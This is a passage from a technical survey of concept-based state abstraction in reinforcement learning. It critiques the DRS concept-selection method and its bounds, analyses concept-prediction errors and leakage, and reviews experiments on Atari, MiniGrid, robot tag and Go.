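For the same reason, ρ cannot change which set is chosen while the ordering constraint holds. A longer run contains at least as many pairs with different best actions, so if any set satisfies constraint 4, the set with the longest run does too. Raising ρ therefore either leaves the choice unchanged or leaves the program without a solution. Raman and colleagues had to drop the ordering constraint, on which their theorem depends, to take the best actions into account.

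### Errors in the action values

In practice the designer has only estimates of the action values. Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most η. A Q-distance compares two estimates, so it is wrong by at most 2η. The same holds for the abstraction error of any set of concepts, since it is the largest of these distances. Write ε̂ for the abstraction error computed from the estimates, c for the best set under the true values, and ĉ for the set with the smallest ε̂. Then

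ε(ĉ) ≤ ε̂(ĉ) + 2η ≤ ε̂(c) + 2η ≤ ε(c) + 4η.

The middle step holds because ĉ has the smallest estimated error. The true abstraction error of the selected set is therefore at most 4η above the minimum, and it can reach that bound. For example, if η = 0.1, two sets with true errors of 1 and 1.4 can both have an estimated error of 1.2, so the estimates don't show which is better.

Substituting this result into the loss bound gives a limit of 2(ε(c) + 4η)/(1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is informative for a set with ε(c) = 0 only if η is below 0.0125 at γ = 0.9, or below 0.00125 at γ = 0.99. Raman and colleagues estimate the values with a neural network trained by a form of Q-learning, which does not guarantee any limit on the network's largest error.

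The theorem is also stated for Q^π, the action values of the designer's learned policy. The part about abstraction error holds for any policy, but the loss bound needs values close to Q*. Suppose that going left in one state leads to a room where the best action gives a reward of 10, but the learned policy takes an action that gives none. In another state, going left ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of going left are 9 and 0, but under the learned policy both are 0. A program that uses Q^π could therefore merge these states with no measured error.

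### When the smaller ε gives the lower return

Even with exact values, the set with the smallest ε may not have the highest return. This can happen in a task with one step, four equally likely states and two actions.

| State | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose k = 1 and the bank has two concepts. "Rich" is true in states 1 and 2, where both actions give high rewards. "Left is best" is true in states 1 and 3.

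| Pair of states | Q-distance | Best actions differ | "Rich" separates them | "Left is best" separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | no | yes | no |
| 2 and 4 | 9 | no | yes | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | yes | no | yes |

"Rich" merges only pairs of states at distance 1, so its ε is 1, but the agent cannot tell which action is better in either cell. It averages 9.5 in the rich cell and 0.5 in the other, for a mean return of 5. "Left is best" merges state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4, so its ε is 9. The agent still takes the best action in every state, and its mean return of (10 + 10 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5.5 is optimal.

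At ρ = 0, DRS selects "rich", with or without the ordering constraint. "Rich" separates pairs with a total distance of 38, compared with 22 for "left is best". It separates two of the four pairs that have different best actions. If ρ = 0.75 and the program omits the ordering constraint, "rich" fails constraint 4 and DRS selects "left is best".

Keeping the ordering constraint would reverse this result. "Left is best" merges states 1 and 3, the third pair on the list, so only the first two pairs can count. That is two of the four pairs with different best actions, again a share of 0.5, so neither concept satisfies ρ = 0.75. When the program has no solution, Raman and colleagues lower ρ in steps of 0.05. At 0.5 both concepts would qualify, and DRS would select "rich".

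Q-distance is misleading here because it includes differences that don't affect the choice of action. Both actions give 9 more reward in state 1 than in state 3, but left is better by 1 in both states. In a one-step task, γ is effectively 0 and the loss bound is 2ε, so the limit is 2 for "rich" and 18 for "left is best". The bound is correct for both concepts, but the one with the lower limit loses more reward. The example also contradicts the assumption, used in Raman and colleagues' theorem on human intervention, that a smaller ε gives at least as high a value when predictors are perfect.

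In longer tasks, the values matter too. If an earlier decision determines whether the agent reaches state 1 or state 3, Q-learning with only "left is best" cannot account for the difference in value between them, as in the example with the Rich and Poor states.

### The algorithm that Raman and colleagues ran

In the experiments, DRS omits the ordering constraint and uses ρ = 0.75. Raman and colleagues call the constraint overly pessimistic, and restoring it lowered the return in CartPole. Without it, however, DRS minimises the total distance of the merged pairs, which can be small even when the largest distance is not.

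An example with six equally likely states shows the difference. In a one-step task, action a gives rewards of 0, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and action b gives a reward of 5 in every state, so the Q-distance between two states is the difference between their rewards for a. The four states where a gives 5 are the middle states. The concept "extreme" is true in the states where a gives 0 or 10. The concept "upper" is true in the state where a gives 10 and in two of the middle states.

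| Concept | Cells, by what a pays | Total merged distance | ε | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "extreme" | {0, 10} and {5, 5, 5, 5} | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| "upper" | {0, 5, 5} and {10, 5, 5} | 20 | 5 | 5.83 |

"Extreme" merges one pair at distance 10, and "upper" merges four pairs at distance 5, so minimising the total distance selects "extreme". But "extreme" has twice the ε and gives a lower return. With "upper", the agent takes b in the lower cell and a in the upper one, which is optimal in every state. With "extreme", neither action averages more than 5 in the cell {0, 10}. The ordering constraint would have prevented this choice, because "extreme" merges the pair at the top of the list and so none of its pairs could count.

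Constraint 4 doesn't prevent it. Both actions are optimal in the middle states, but π* takes only one of them. Suppose it takes a in all four. Then π* takes b only in the state where a yields 0, so five pairs of states have different actions. "Extreme" separates four of these pairs, or 80%, and satisfies ρ = 0.75. "Upper" separates three, or 60%, and fails. The result is the same if π* takes b in all the middle states. Under the constraint, a tie counts as a disagreement whenever the policy breaks it differently in two states. Jong and Stone had encountered the same difficulty with learned values.

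With more states, the largest distance can exceed the smallest possible ε by any factor. Suppose 101 states have a value of 0, another 101 have a value of 0.1, and one has a value of 10. A concept that is true only in the state worth 10 has an ε of 0.1, but it merges 101² pairs of states that distance apart, for a total of about 1,020. A concept that is true only in the states worth 0.1 merges the state worth 10 with all those worth 0. Its ε is 10, but its total is only 1,010. If all states are equally likely, the second concept may be reasonable for the average return, since only one state in 203 has a very different value, but it is a poor choice for the worst state, which the theorem is about.

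The program also covers only the states in a sample. Raman and colleagues compute the Q-distances from 200,000 steps of π* and compare best actions over 10,000 steps. An unseen state cannot raise the measured ε, so the true ε over all states may be higher. If the agent visits a state once every 100,000 steps on average, at independent times, the larger sample has about a 14% chance of missing it, and the smaller one has about a 90% chance.

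The states also come from running π*, and a concept-based policy may visit others. A skilled CartPole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its runs contain few of the steep angles that a less skilled policy would have to recover from. The concepts that matter for recovery may then receive little credit.

The optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to DRS as Raman and colleagues ran it. The loss bound still holds for whatever concepts DRS selects, provided their ε is computed from the true action values in all states, but nothing guarantees that this ε is close to the smallest possible. Evidence for the tested algorithm has to come from its performance in experiments.

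### What has to exist before selection

DRS takes π* and its action values as inputs, so the designer must first train an agent without concepts, then train a second policy that uses the chosen concepts. An abstraction chosen this way can give people a policy they can read, but it cannot save learning time. The designer also needs the values of all K candidate concepts in the sampled states, including those that DRS later discards.

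*Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration*, by Cobo, Zang and colleagues, uses the actions of human players in place of π*. It keeps the state features that help predict which action a person took. One version starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose absence reduces prediction accuracy least, until the loss becomes too large. This approach aims at the weaker condition and needs no action values. The agent then learns its own policy on the remaining features from complete returns, because Q-learning can fail when it groups states that share only a best action.

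Cobo and colleagues tested this on a version of the video game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Fourteen people without special training provided demonstrations, reaching the goal in 31% to 55% of their games. The researchers used only the successful games. The method kept between 9 and 12 of the 306 features, and an agent trained on these features reached the goal in 97% of games. The policy that guides the selection can therefore be far from optimal, as long as its actions depend on the right features.

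Demonstrations share one weakness with constraint 4. A player's choice of one action in a state doesn't mean that the other actions were worse. If players have habits that don't affect the result, a selection method may keep features that explain only those habits.

Methods for classifying images and text also use a trained model as a guide. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a black-box classifier and a large pool of unnamed concepts that a neural network found. In each round, it identifies the inputs on which the current concepts reproduce the classifier's outputs worst, and adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining difference. It also tracks the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the selected concepts explain. If this share levels off at a low value, the pool lacks the necessary concepts.

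A designer can make a similar check before running DRS by computing ε for the entire bank. Removing concepts can only merge more states, so no selection of k concepts has a smaller ε than the full bank of K. If the full bank merges states that need different actions, the designer has to add a concept that separates them.

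## Wrong concept predictions: what can still be guaranteed

DRS computes the abstraction error from true concept values, but a deployed policy uses predicted ones, and each wrong prediction can move a state into a different cell. On the ring of four states, the concept "even" allows optimal behaviour. If the predictor misclassifies state 1 as even, states 1, 2 and 4 share one cell and state 3 is alone in the other, as with the concept "divisible by 3". This one mistake raises ε from 0 to 1.9 and lowers the mean value of the best policy from 9.5 to 9.07.

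A trained neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its yes-or-no answers are also a function ĝ of the state. This makes ĝ a state abstraction, and the limit of 2ε/(1 − γ)² applies to it with ε(ĝ) in place of ε(g). But a designer who works from the true concept values knows only ε(g), and even a very accurate predictor can have a much larger ε(ĝ).

### One mistake per concept is enough

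Raman and colleagues model an imperfect predictor by choosing, for each concept i, a set T_i of states in which its answer is wrong. The size of this set follows from the concept accuracy δ_i:

|T_i| / |S| = 1 − δ_i.

They then let an adversary choose which states go into each set. If every selected concept has an accuracy below 1, the adversary can raise ε to the largest Q-distance between any two states in the problem. The construction has three steps:

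1. Find the two states s and s′ with the largest Q-distance.
2. List the selected concepts whose values differ between s and s′.
3. Flip each of those concepts in state s, and leave the other concepts correct there.

Now s has the same string of values as s′, so the two states share a cell, and the abstraction error is as large as it would be with no concepts. If the given accuracies imply more mistakes, the adversary can put the rest in other states. In a problem with 10,000 states, the adversary can make s and s′ share a cell even when every concept is 99.99% accurate. Selecting more concepts doesn't help, because the adversary can flip their values too.

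The lemma gives a worst-case guarantee, and its ε depends only on the worst pair of states. Suppose a one-step task has 1,000 equally likely states, and in each state one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A single concept shows which action is better, but the predictor gets it wrong in one state. This error raises ε from 0 to 1, the highest possible value, so the lemma no longer guarantees anything for the worst state. That is correct, because the agent gets no reward in the state where the prediction is wrong, but the mean return drops only from 1 to 0.999.

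### What remains for the average return

The average loss can still be bounded if the agent seldom acts in misread states, meaning states where the predicted concept values are wrong. Suppose a policy π designed for true concept values runs on predicted values instead. Let u be the largest expected loss in return from a single wrong action, assuming the agent receives true values from the next step on. Let N be the expected number of steps the agent spends in misread states, with a visit at step t counted as γ^t. Then the average loss relative to running π on true values is at most u × N.

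To see why, suppose an agent receives predicted values for the first t steps and true values afterwards. Extending the predicted values by one step changes the outcome only if the agent is in a misread state at that step, and the resulting loss is at most γ^t × u. Adding up these losses over all steps gives a total of at most u × N.

On the ring, if the predictor misreads state 1 as "even", the agent goes right from there and loses 0.9. An agent that starts in state 1 makes this mistake immediately, an agent that starts in state 4 makes it one step later, and agents that start elsewhere never make it. So N = (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, and the mean loss is 0.43, as before.

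If the predictor instead misreads state 2 as odd, the agent stays there and repeats the mistake forever, losing 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 each time. N is now 10/4 = 2.5 and the mean loss is 2.25. Both predictors are right in three states out of four, and each wrong action loses the same amount, yet the second predictor's mean loss is more than five times as large. Retraining the policy on the predicted values doesn't help in either case, because no rule with one action per predicted cell does better.

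Concept accuracy can't replace N because it counts every state equally. To estimate N, a designer has to run the policy with its concept predictor, since the predictor's mistakes change which states the agent visits.

### Random mistakes and DRS-log

Raman and colleagues also consider mistakes that occur at random, independently across states and concepts. If a concept has different true values in two states, the predicted values differ when the predictor is right about both states or wrong about both. The probability of this is

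δ² + (1 − δ)².

In the experiments, concepts about velocity in CartPole had accuracies of at least 85%, and the other learned concepts had accuracies of at least 95%. The table gives the probability that at least one predicted concept separates two states, given the number of concepts that distinguish them.

| Accuracy | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
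| 85% | 0.745 | 0.935 | 0.983 |

These probabilities are for a single pair, but ε depends on every pair. Suppose there are 100 pairs with no states in common, each with a large Q-distance and each distinguished by two concepts predicted with 95% accuracy. The chance that every pair remains distinguishable is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Random mistakes are much less harmful than adversarial ones, but assuming that mistakes are random doesn't restore the guarantee for the worst state.

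DRS-log is a version of DRS for imperfect predictors. It replaces the constraint that defines separation with

log(1 − Y(s, s′)) ≥ Σ x_j log(1 − p_j), summed over the concepts j with c_j(s) ≠ c_j(s′),

where p_j = δ_j² + (1 − δ_j)². A pair fails to separate only if all of its distinguishing concepts fail, and the probability of that is the product of the terms 1 − p_j. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a solver can handle. With two concepts at 95%, Y can be at most 0.991. Y has to take fractional values here, because Y = 1 would make the left side minus infinity. The bound is conservative in one respect, since it ignores concepts that have the same true value in both states, although a mistake about one of the states would separate them.

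The new constraint can change which concepts are best. Suppose k = 1 and one candidate separates a pair at distance 10 with 85% accuracy, while the other separates a pair at distance 8 with 99% accuracy. DRS selects the first. DRS-log selects the second because its credit is 0.980 × 8 = 7.84, compared with 0.745 × 10 = 7.45 for the first. DRS-log also gives some credit to a concept that separates a pair already separated by another selected concept, whereas DRS gives none. Because DRS-log's selection depends on the accuracies, it may no longer be suitable once people correct some of the concepts.

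The independence assumption fails badly for rare concepts. If a door is open in 5% of states, a predictor that always outputs "closed" is 95% accurate. The formula then gives a probability of 0.905 that the predictor distinguishes an open-door state from a closed-door state, but the actual probability is 0.

Mistakes about different concepts can also have the same cause. In MiniGrid, a grid world with a key and a door, five yes-or-no concepts describe the agent's horizontal position. A predictor that mistakes one column for the next gets two of them wrong. If two concepts are each predicted with 95% accuracy but always fail together, they separate a pair of states with probability 0.905, the same as one concept alone.

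Finally, a predictor can keep two states distinct but swap their concept values by being wrong about both. A policy designed for the true values may then take the wrong action in each state. These swaps are included as successes through the term (1 − δ)². The term is small at the accuracies in the table, but a predictor that is always wrong would get a perfect score.

### Scores that carry more than the concept

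Raman and colleagues' learned predictors pass on logits. These are graded scores, typically positive for "yes" and negative for "no", so they can leak information beyond the yes-or-no values.

Suppose a predictor for "divisible by 3" gives a score of 2 in state 3, −1 in the neighbouring states 2 and 4, and −3 in state 1. Rounded to yes or no, every score is correct. But a policy that uses the scores themselves can stay when the score is 2 or −3 and go right when it is −1, which is optimal in every state. With only the yes-or-no values, no policy does better than 9.07. A person shown only those values would see "not divisible by 3" in both states 1 and 2, and could not tell why the agent stays in state 1 but leaves state 2.

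Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found this effect in image classifiers. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, they trained models to grade knee x-rays from one concept at a time and compared them with an oracle, a model given the concept's true value. When they trained the concept predictor and the grader together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. A model restricted to the concept should not beat the oracle by so much, so the concept score must have carried other information about the grade.

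Training the predictor first, without reference to the task, brought the errors close to the oracle's. Raman and colleagues train their policies in this order, but this order doesn't rule out leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so they could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. A second network, given only the predictor's scores, still told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores depended on how far each image lay from the predictor's boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance was related to which digit the image showed.

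The limit on value loss still holds under leakage. States with different yes-or-no predictions also have different scores, so scores can split the cells of ĝ but never merge them, and the best policy on scores is at least as good as the best policy on ĝ. However, a high return no longer shows that the concepts separate the right states. If every state has slightly different scores, each state is its own cell and ε is 0 whichever concepts the designer chose. The number of cells can also exceed 2^k, so bounds on the data needed for learning that assume at most 2^k cells no longer apply.

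In Pong, DRS did poorly with perfect predictors but matched or beat the other selection methods with learned ones. Raman and colleagues attribute this to concepts that make better use of uncertainty, but leakage could produce the same pattern.

### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the label y once the yes-or-no values c are known:

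I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a policy, y can be the action. If the policy always takes the same action for the same scores, the second term is 0, and leakage is how uncertain a person who sees only the yes-or-no values remains about the action. In the example with scores of 2, −1 and −3, that person knows what the agent will do in state 3 but can't tell the other three states apart. The agent stays in one of those and goes right in two. If all four states are equally likely, the leakage is 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits.

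High concept accuracy does not ensure low leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the name helps it predict that a person is male.

Low measured leakage can mislead as well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, measured as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. Two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so its concepts do not explain its predictions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

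### Keeping the extra information or removing it

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts don't contain enough information for the task. On photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled inputs identified 73.3%. The second model's training penalised errors made when all 22 concepts had their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models, so the two models used the concepts similarly.

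Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra inputs must supply the information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of the representation that a person would correct. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can still do arbitrarily large harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds to any desired precision.

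Correcting a concept can do harm. Suppose the policy receives an extra input that is 1 whenever the predictor has the concept wrong, and has learned to reverse the concept's value when that input is 1. The policy acts correctly until a person corrects the concept, and then it reverses the correct value.

To reduce such harm, Verghese and colleagues add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the model's error. They tested this on the bird photographs, using sets of 50 concepts. With only the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, 91.2% of the sampled sequences of corrections made the model worse at some point than it was before any correction. Adding the new penalty reduced this to 51.4%. The worst increase in error fell by 92.6% on average, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

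The most direct way to remove leakage through scores is to round them. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding returned accuracy to about 50% on tasks where the concepts carried no information about the label. Rounding can also reduce accuracy on useful tasks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute part of this loss to predictors that treat concepts separately and so can predict impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Their alternative predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the image and the earlier predictions. This suits related concepts such as positions on a grid, but a mistake in one prediction can affect the next, and DRS-log ignores this kind of dependence.

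Even rounded concepts can carry information unrelated to their names. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits. Even a few concepts can define many cells, which helps explain this result. Rounding therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy uses a concept for the reason its name suggests.

For a concept-based policy, rounding makes the theorems applicable again, because the policy receives exactly the values of ĝ. A designer can estimate ε(ĝ) by running the predictor on sampled states, and can also train one policy on scores and another on rounded values to compare their returns. Mahinpei and colleagues interpret a similar performance gap in classification as a sign that the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. In reinforcement learning, a gap can also arise because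 the scores reflect the predictor's certainty, which helps an agent act cautiously when a concept is in doubt.

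## Simulated experiments on merged states and concept-based policies

Abel and colleagues tested their method on five tasks small enough to solve exactly, so that they could measure how much value merging loses. All five used γ = 0.95. They solved each task, went through its states in random order, and merged states with a Q-distance of at most ε. They then weighted the states in each cell equally, solved the abstract MDP, and recorded the number of cells and the value of the starting state under the resulting policy. The order of the states affects which ones merge, so they repeated the procedure 20 or 200 times, depending on the task.

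Upworld is a grid with N rows and M columns. The agent can move left, right or up, and it earns a reward for every move that ends in the top row. Moving sideways doesn't change the distance to the top, so all states in a row have the same Q*. Merging at ε = 0 therefore reduces N × M states to N without any loss. In the experiment, 40 states became 10. Merging all states into one would also preserve optimal behaviour, because going up is optimal everywhere, but if each rewarded move earns 1, ε would be about 7.4. The loss theorem's bound would be 5,920, although no state has a value above 20 and the actual loss would be zero.

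Merging also reduced the number of states in NChain without any loss of value. NChain is a chain of ten states in which the agent can advance towards a large reward at the end or return to the start for a small one, and each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.2. In Minefield, a grid with five randomly placed mines, the policy remained very nearly optimal after merging.

The last two tasks were a version of Taxi with 626 states and a random task. In Taxi, neither the number of states nor the value changed much up to an ε of about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025 the number of states fell while the policy kept its full value, and above 0.025 the value dropped sharply. The random task has 100 states and three actions, each of which leads to one of two randomly chosen states. No two states have the same Q*, so nothing merges at ε = 0. As ε increased, the number of states and the value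 both declined smoothly.

Abel and colleagues attribute the sudden drop in Taxi to its goal. Once merging removes information that the agent needs to deliver its passengers, the agent can't finish the task and earns nothing. For example, suppose a cell contains one square where the taxi must drive north and another where it must drive east to get around a wall. If the taxi has to take the same action in both squares, it may drive into the wall forever. The random task has many near-optimal policies, so an agent that loses some information can still do fairly well.

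The discount factor may explain why the drop in Taxi starts where it does. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a state d steps away has value 0.95^(d−1), and each further step lowers the value by 5%. From about 19 steps away, the values of neighbouring states on the route differ by less than 0.02, so the states can begin to merge. Under the same assumption, no state has a value above 1, but the theorem's limit at ε = 0.02 is 16. The policy therefore kept its full value well beyond the range in which the theorem guarantees anything. The experiment doesn't strictly test the limit, because the limit applies to the worst state and the experiment recorded only the value of the starting state.

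### What acting only on concepts costs

In larger tasks nobody knows Q*, so researchers compare a concept-based policy with one that receives the full observation. The best full-observation policy is at least as good as the best concept-based one, because it can compute the concepts from the observation. But training may not find the best policy of either kind, and in practice the learned concept-based policy sometimes does better.

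*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tested concepts in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The defenders learn to keep the attackers away from a goal, and the attackers sweep left, sweep right or move at random. The concepts are whether an opponent is within range, which strategy the attackers are using, which opponent to pursue, and each opponent's relative orientation and distance. During training, an algorithm supplied the true values of these concepts at every step. The training loss combined a penalty for wrong concept predictions with the loss of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

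The table gives the defenders' win rates in simulation, averaged over two training runs. The policy in the middle column received only the concepts for range, strategy and target, but it also had extra inputs without labels.

| Robots per team | All concepts, nothing else | Some concepts and extra inputs | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

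The policy without concepts scored poorly because its training got stuck. Its robots drove in circles and tried to tag constantly, whatever their opponents did. The comparison therefore shows that concept labels helped the agents learn, but not how much value a concept-based policy loses relative to a well-trained unrestricted policy.

Most of the benefit came from two concepts, orientation and distance. With two robots per team, a policy using only these two won 80% of games, while a policy without them won 23%. Both concepts are continuous measurements that preserve much of the detail in the original observation, so the successful policies may have merged relatively few states.

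Concept-based policies also depend on the accuracy of their predictors. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved the two-robot policies to real robots without further training, the win rate of the policy with all concepts fell from 0.83 to 0.25, below the 0.35 of the policy without concepts. The predictor predicted the wrong target 92% of the time, compared with 20% in simulation.

### Relations between objects in Atari games

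Reading concepts directly from the simulator lets a designer separate the effect of using concepts from the effect of predicting them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) does this for nine Atari games. A program reads each object's position, size and colour from the game's memory, and fixed formulas turn these into relations such as distances and speeds. With no concept predictor to train, the only training loss is PPO's. PPO trains a small network on these values, and another algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, which chooses an action by comparing one value at a time with a threshold. In Skiing, for instance, the agent goes right in one state because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

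The comparison policy is a larger network trained with PPO on screen images for the same 20 million frames. The table shows average scores over three training runs. The concept-based agents in the table had no human guidance beyond the concept definitions.

| Game | Concepts | Images | Images, older game version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
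| Boxing | 97.1 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

Delfosse and colleagues ran their concept-based agents only on the newer version of the games, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On that version, these agents scored higher than the image-based agents in seven games, although the differences in Bowling and Pong are smaller than the variation between runs. In Skiing, both did worse than random play. The image-based agents did far better in Asterix and Kangaroo when actions were not repeated in this way. The results show that concepts can compete with images under equal conditions, but in some games the image-based scores are not close to the best achievable.

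They also trained agents with human guidance, removing concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, adding rewards. The Skiing score improved to −6,530, while the Boxing score fell to 69.0. The extra rewards change what the agent learns to do, so the gain in Skiing cannot be attributed to the concepts alone.

Removing the relations merges no additional states and so doesn't change ε, because distances and speeds follow from the objects' current and previous positions. Without the relations, the neural networks did noticeably worse only in Seaquest, but the decision trees did worse in six games. A tree can check whether the ball is higher than the paddle with one comparison if it receives the vertical distance between them, but it needs many comparisons to approximate the answer from the two positions. A good policy may therefore exist on the cells but be too complicated for a readable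 tree.

An agent can also score well while relying on the wrong concept. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights correlate at 0.996. The decision tree showed that the agent positioned its own paddle by the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the concept-based and the image-based agents dropped to the level of random play. An agent trained without any concepts about the opponent played well in both versions. Measuring abstraction error only during normal play would not reveal this problem, because the two heights then distinguish nearly the same states.

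### Training with few concept labels

Reading concepts from a game's memory takes little effort, but in most real tasks people would have to label them. The LICORICE algorithm of Ye and colleagues reduces the number of labels needed. It alternates between two stages. In the first, it collects states that the current policy visits, discards most of them at random so that the rest are less alike, and asks for labels where five separately trained predictors disagree most. It then trains the concept predictor on these labels. In the second stage, it freezes the predictor and trains the policy with PPO.

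The main experiments used labels from the simulators in place of error-free human labels. The table gives reward as a share of what PPO achieved with the true concept values. Concept error is the share of wrong predictions, except in CartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

| Task | Concepts | Labels | Share of reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, from images | 4 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
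| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

A single-agent version of the method that Zabounidis and colleagues used earned similar rewards, but it needed between one million and 15 million labels.

The reference policy also acts on concepts, so these shares measure only the loss from predicting concepts from images, not any loss from using concepts at all. Using concepts caused no loss in CartPole or Pong, where the reference policy reached the maximum scores of 500 and 21.

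Alternating between the stages matters because the states an agent visits change as it improves. In CartPole, a version that collected all its labels in one round earned 53% of the reference reward. This fits the earlier result that the average loss depends on how much time the agent spends in misread states.

Concept accuracy was a poor guide to reward across tasks. With 1,000 labels in Pong, 65% of the concept predictions were wrong, yet the policy earned 99% of the reference reward. Each concept in Pong has at least 88 possible values, and a prediction off by one value counts as an error even if it hardly affects play. The policy also learned from the predicted values, so it could adapt to consistent mistakes. In CartPole, the best of the simpler labelling methods had a mean squared error of 0.10 but earned only 36% of the reference reward.

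Ye and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. With these labels, the agents earned 83% of the reference reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but at most 22% in the other three tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these figures are weak evidence of how well automatic labelling works today.

### Concepts found by clustering

An algorithm can also find the concepts, which removes the need for labels. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) trains an ordinary agent, then freezes the part of its network that turns an observation into a list of numbers. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, sorts these lists into 64 clusters. A new policy receives only the number of the current cluster, so the state abstraction has at most 64 cells and no graded scores through which other information could leak.

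Pravetz tested this on a 7 × 7 Go board against the program GnuGo. An agent trained with PPO won 99.1% of its games with clusters and 98.5% without them. An agent trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, won 64.1% with clusters and 54.5% without. Pravetz attributes the DQN difference to random exploratory moves that the agent without clusters still made during the test.

Pravetz tested whether the clusters determine the agent's moves by replacing the cluster in each of 500 positions with five alternatives. The chosen action changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. Since the policy has no other description of the position, this figure mainly reflects how often two clusters lead to different moves, and it doesn't show that the positions needed different moves. A second test gives better evidence on that point. Whenever a chosen cluster came up, he replaced the agent's move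 with a random legal one. For one cluster, which covered 15.4% of positions, the win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common cluster, which covered 33%, it fell only to 90.6%.

Win rate is a weak test of the abstraction. A third agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, assigned every position it met to the same cluster and still won 98% of its games, compared with 3.5% for a random player. Its policy could not respond to the board, so it presumably won by following a fixed order of preference among the moves, skipping points that were already occupied. If one cluster is enough to beat GnuGo on this board, a high win rate with 64 clusters doesn't show that they separate the right positions.

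The same method failed in the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle. The PPO agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, and that the clusters contain frames that look alike but require opposite moves. The original agent played well using the same lists of numbers, so the lists must have contained enough information, and the clustering removed it. K-means merges states whose lists are close, even if their action values differ. In Pong, where the agent also has to track a ball, the named concepts of Ye and colleagues include the ball's velocity and allow a perfect score.

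Named concepts and clusters are both state abstractions, and the theorems apply equally to both. But a person can check "door open" against the screen, while "cluster 16" means nothing until someone has studied the positions in it. That work may have to be repeated if the clusters change. When Pravetz reran K-means with different random seeds, the agreement between the resulting clusters was 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. Named concepts also need less explanation, because six yes-or-no definitions can describe 64 cells, whereas 64 clusters each need their own explanation.

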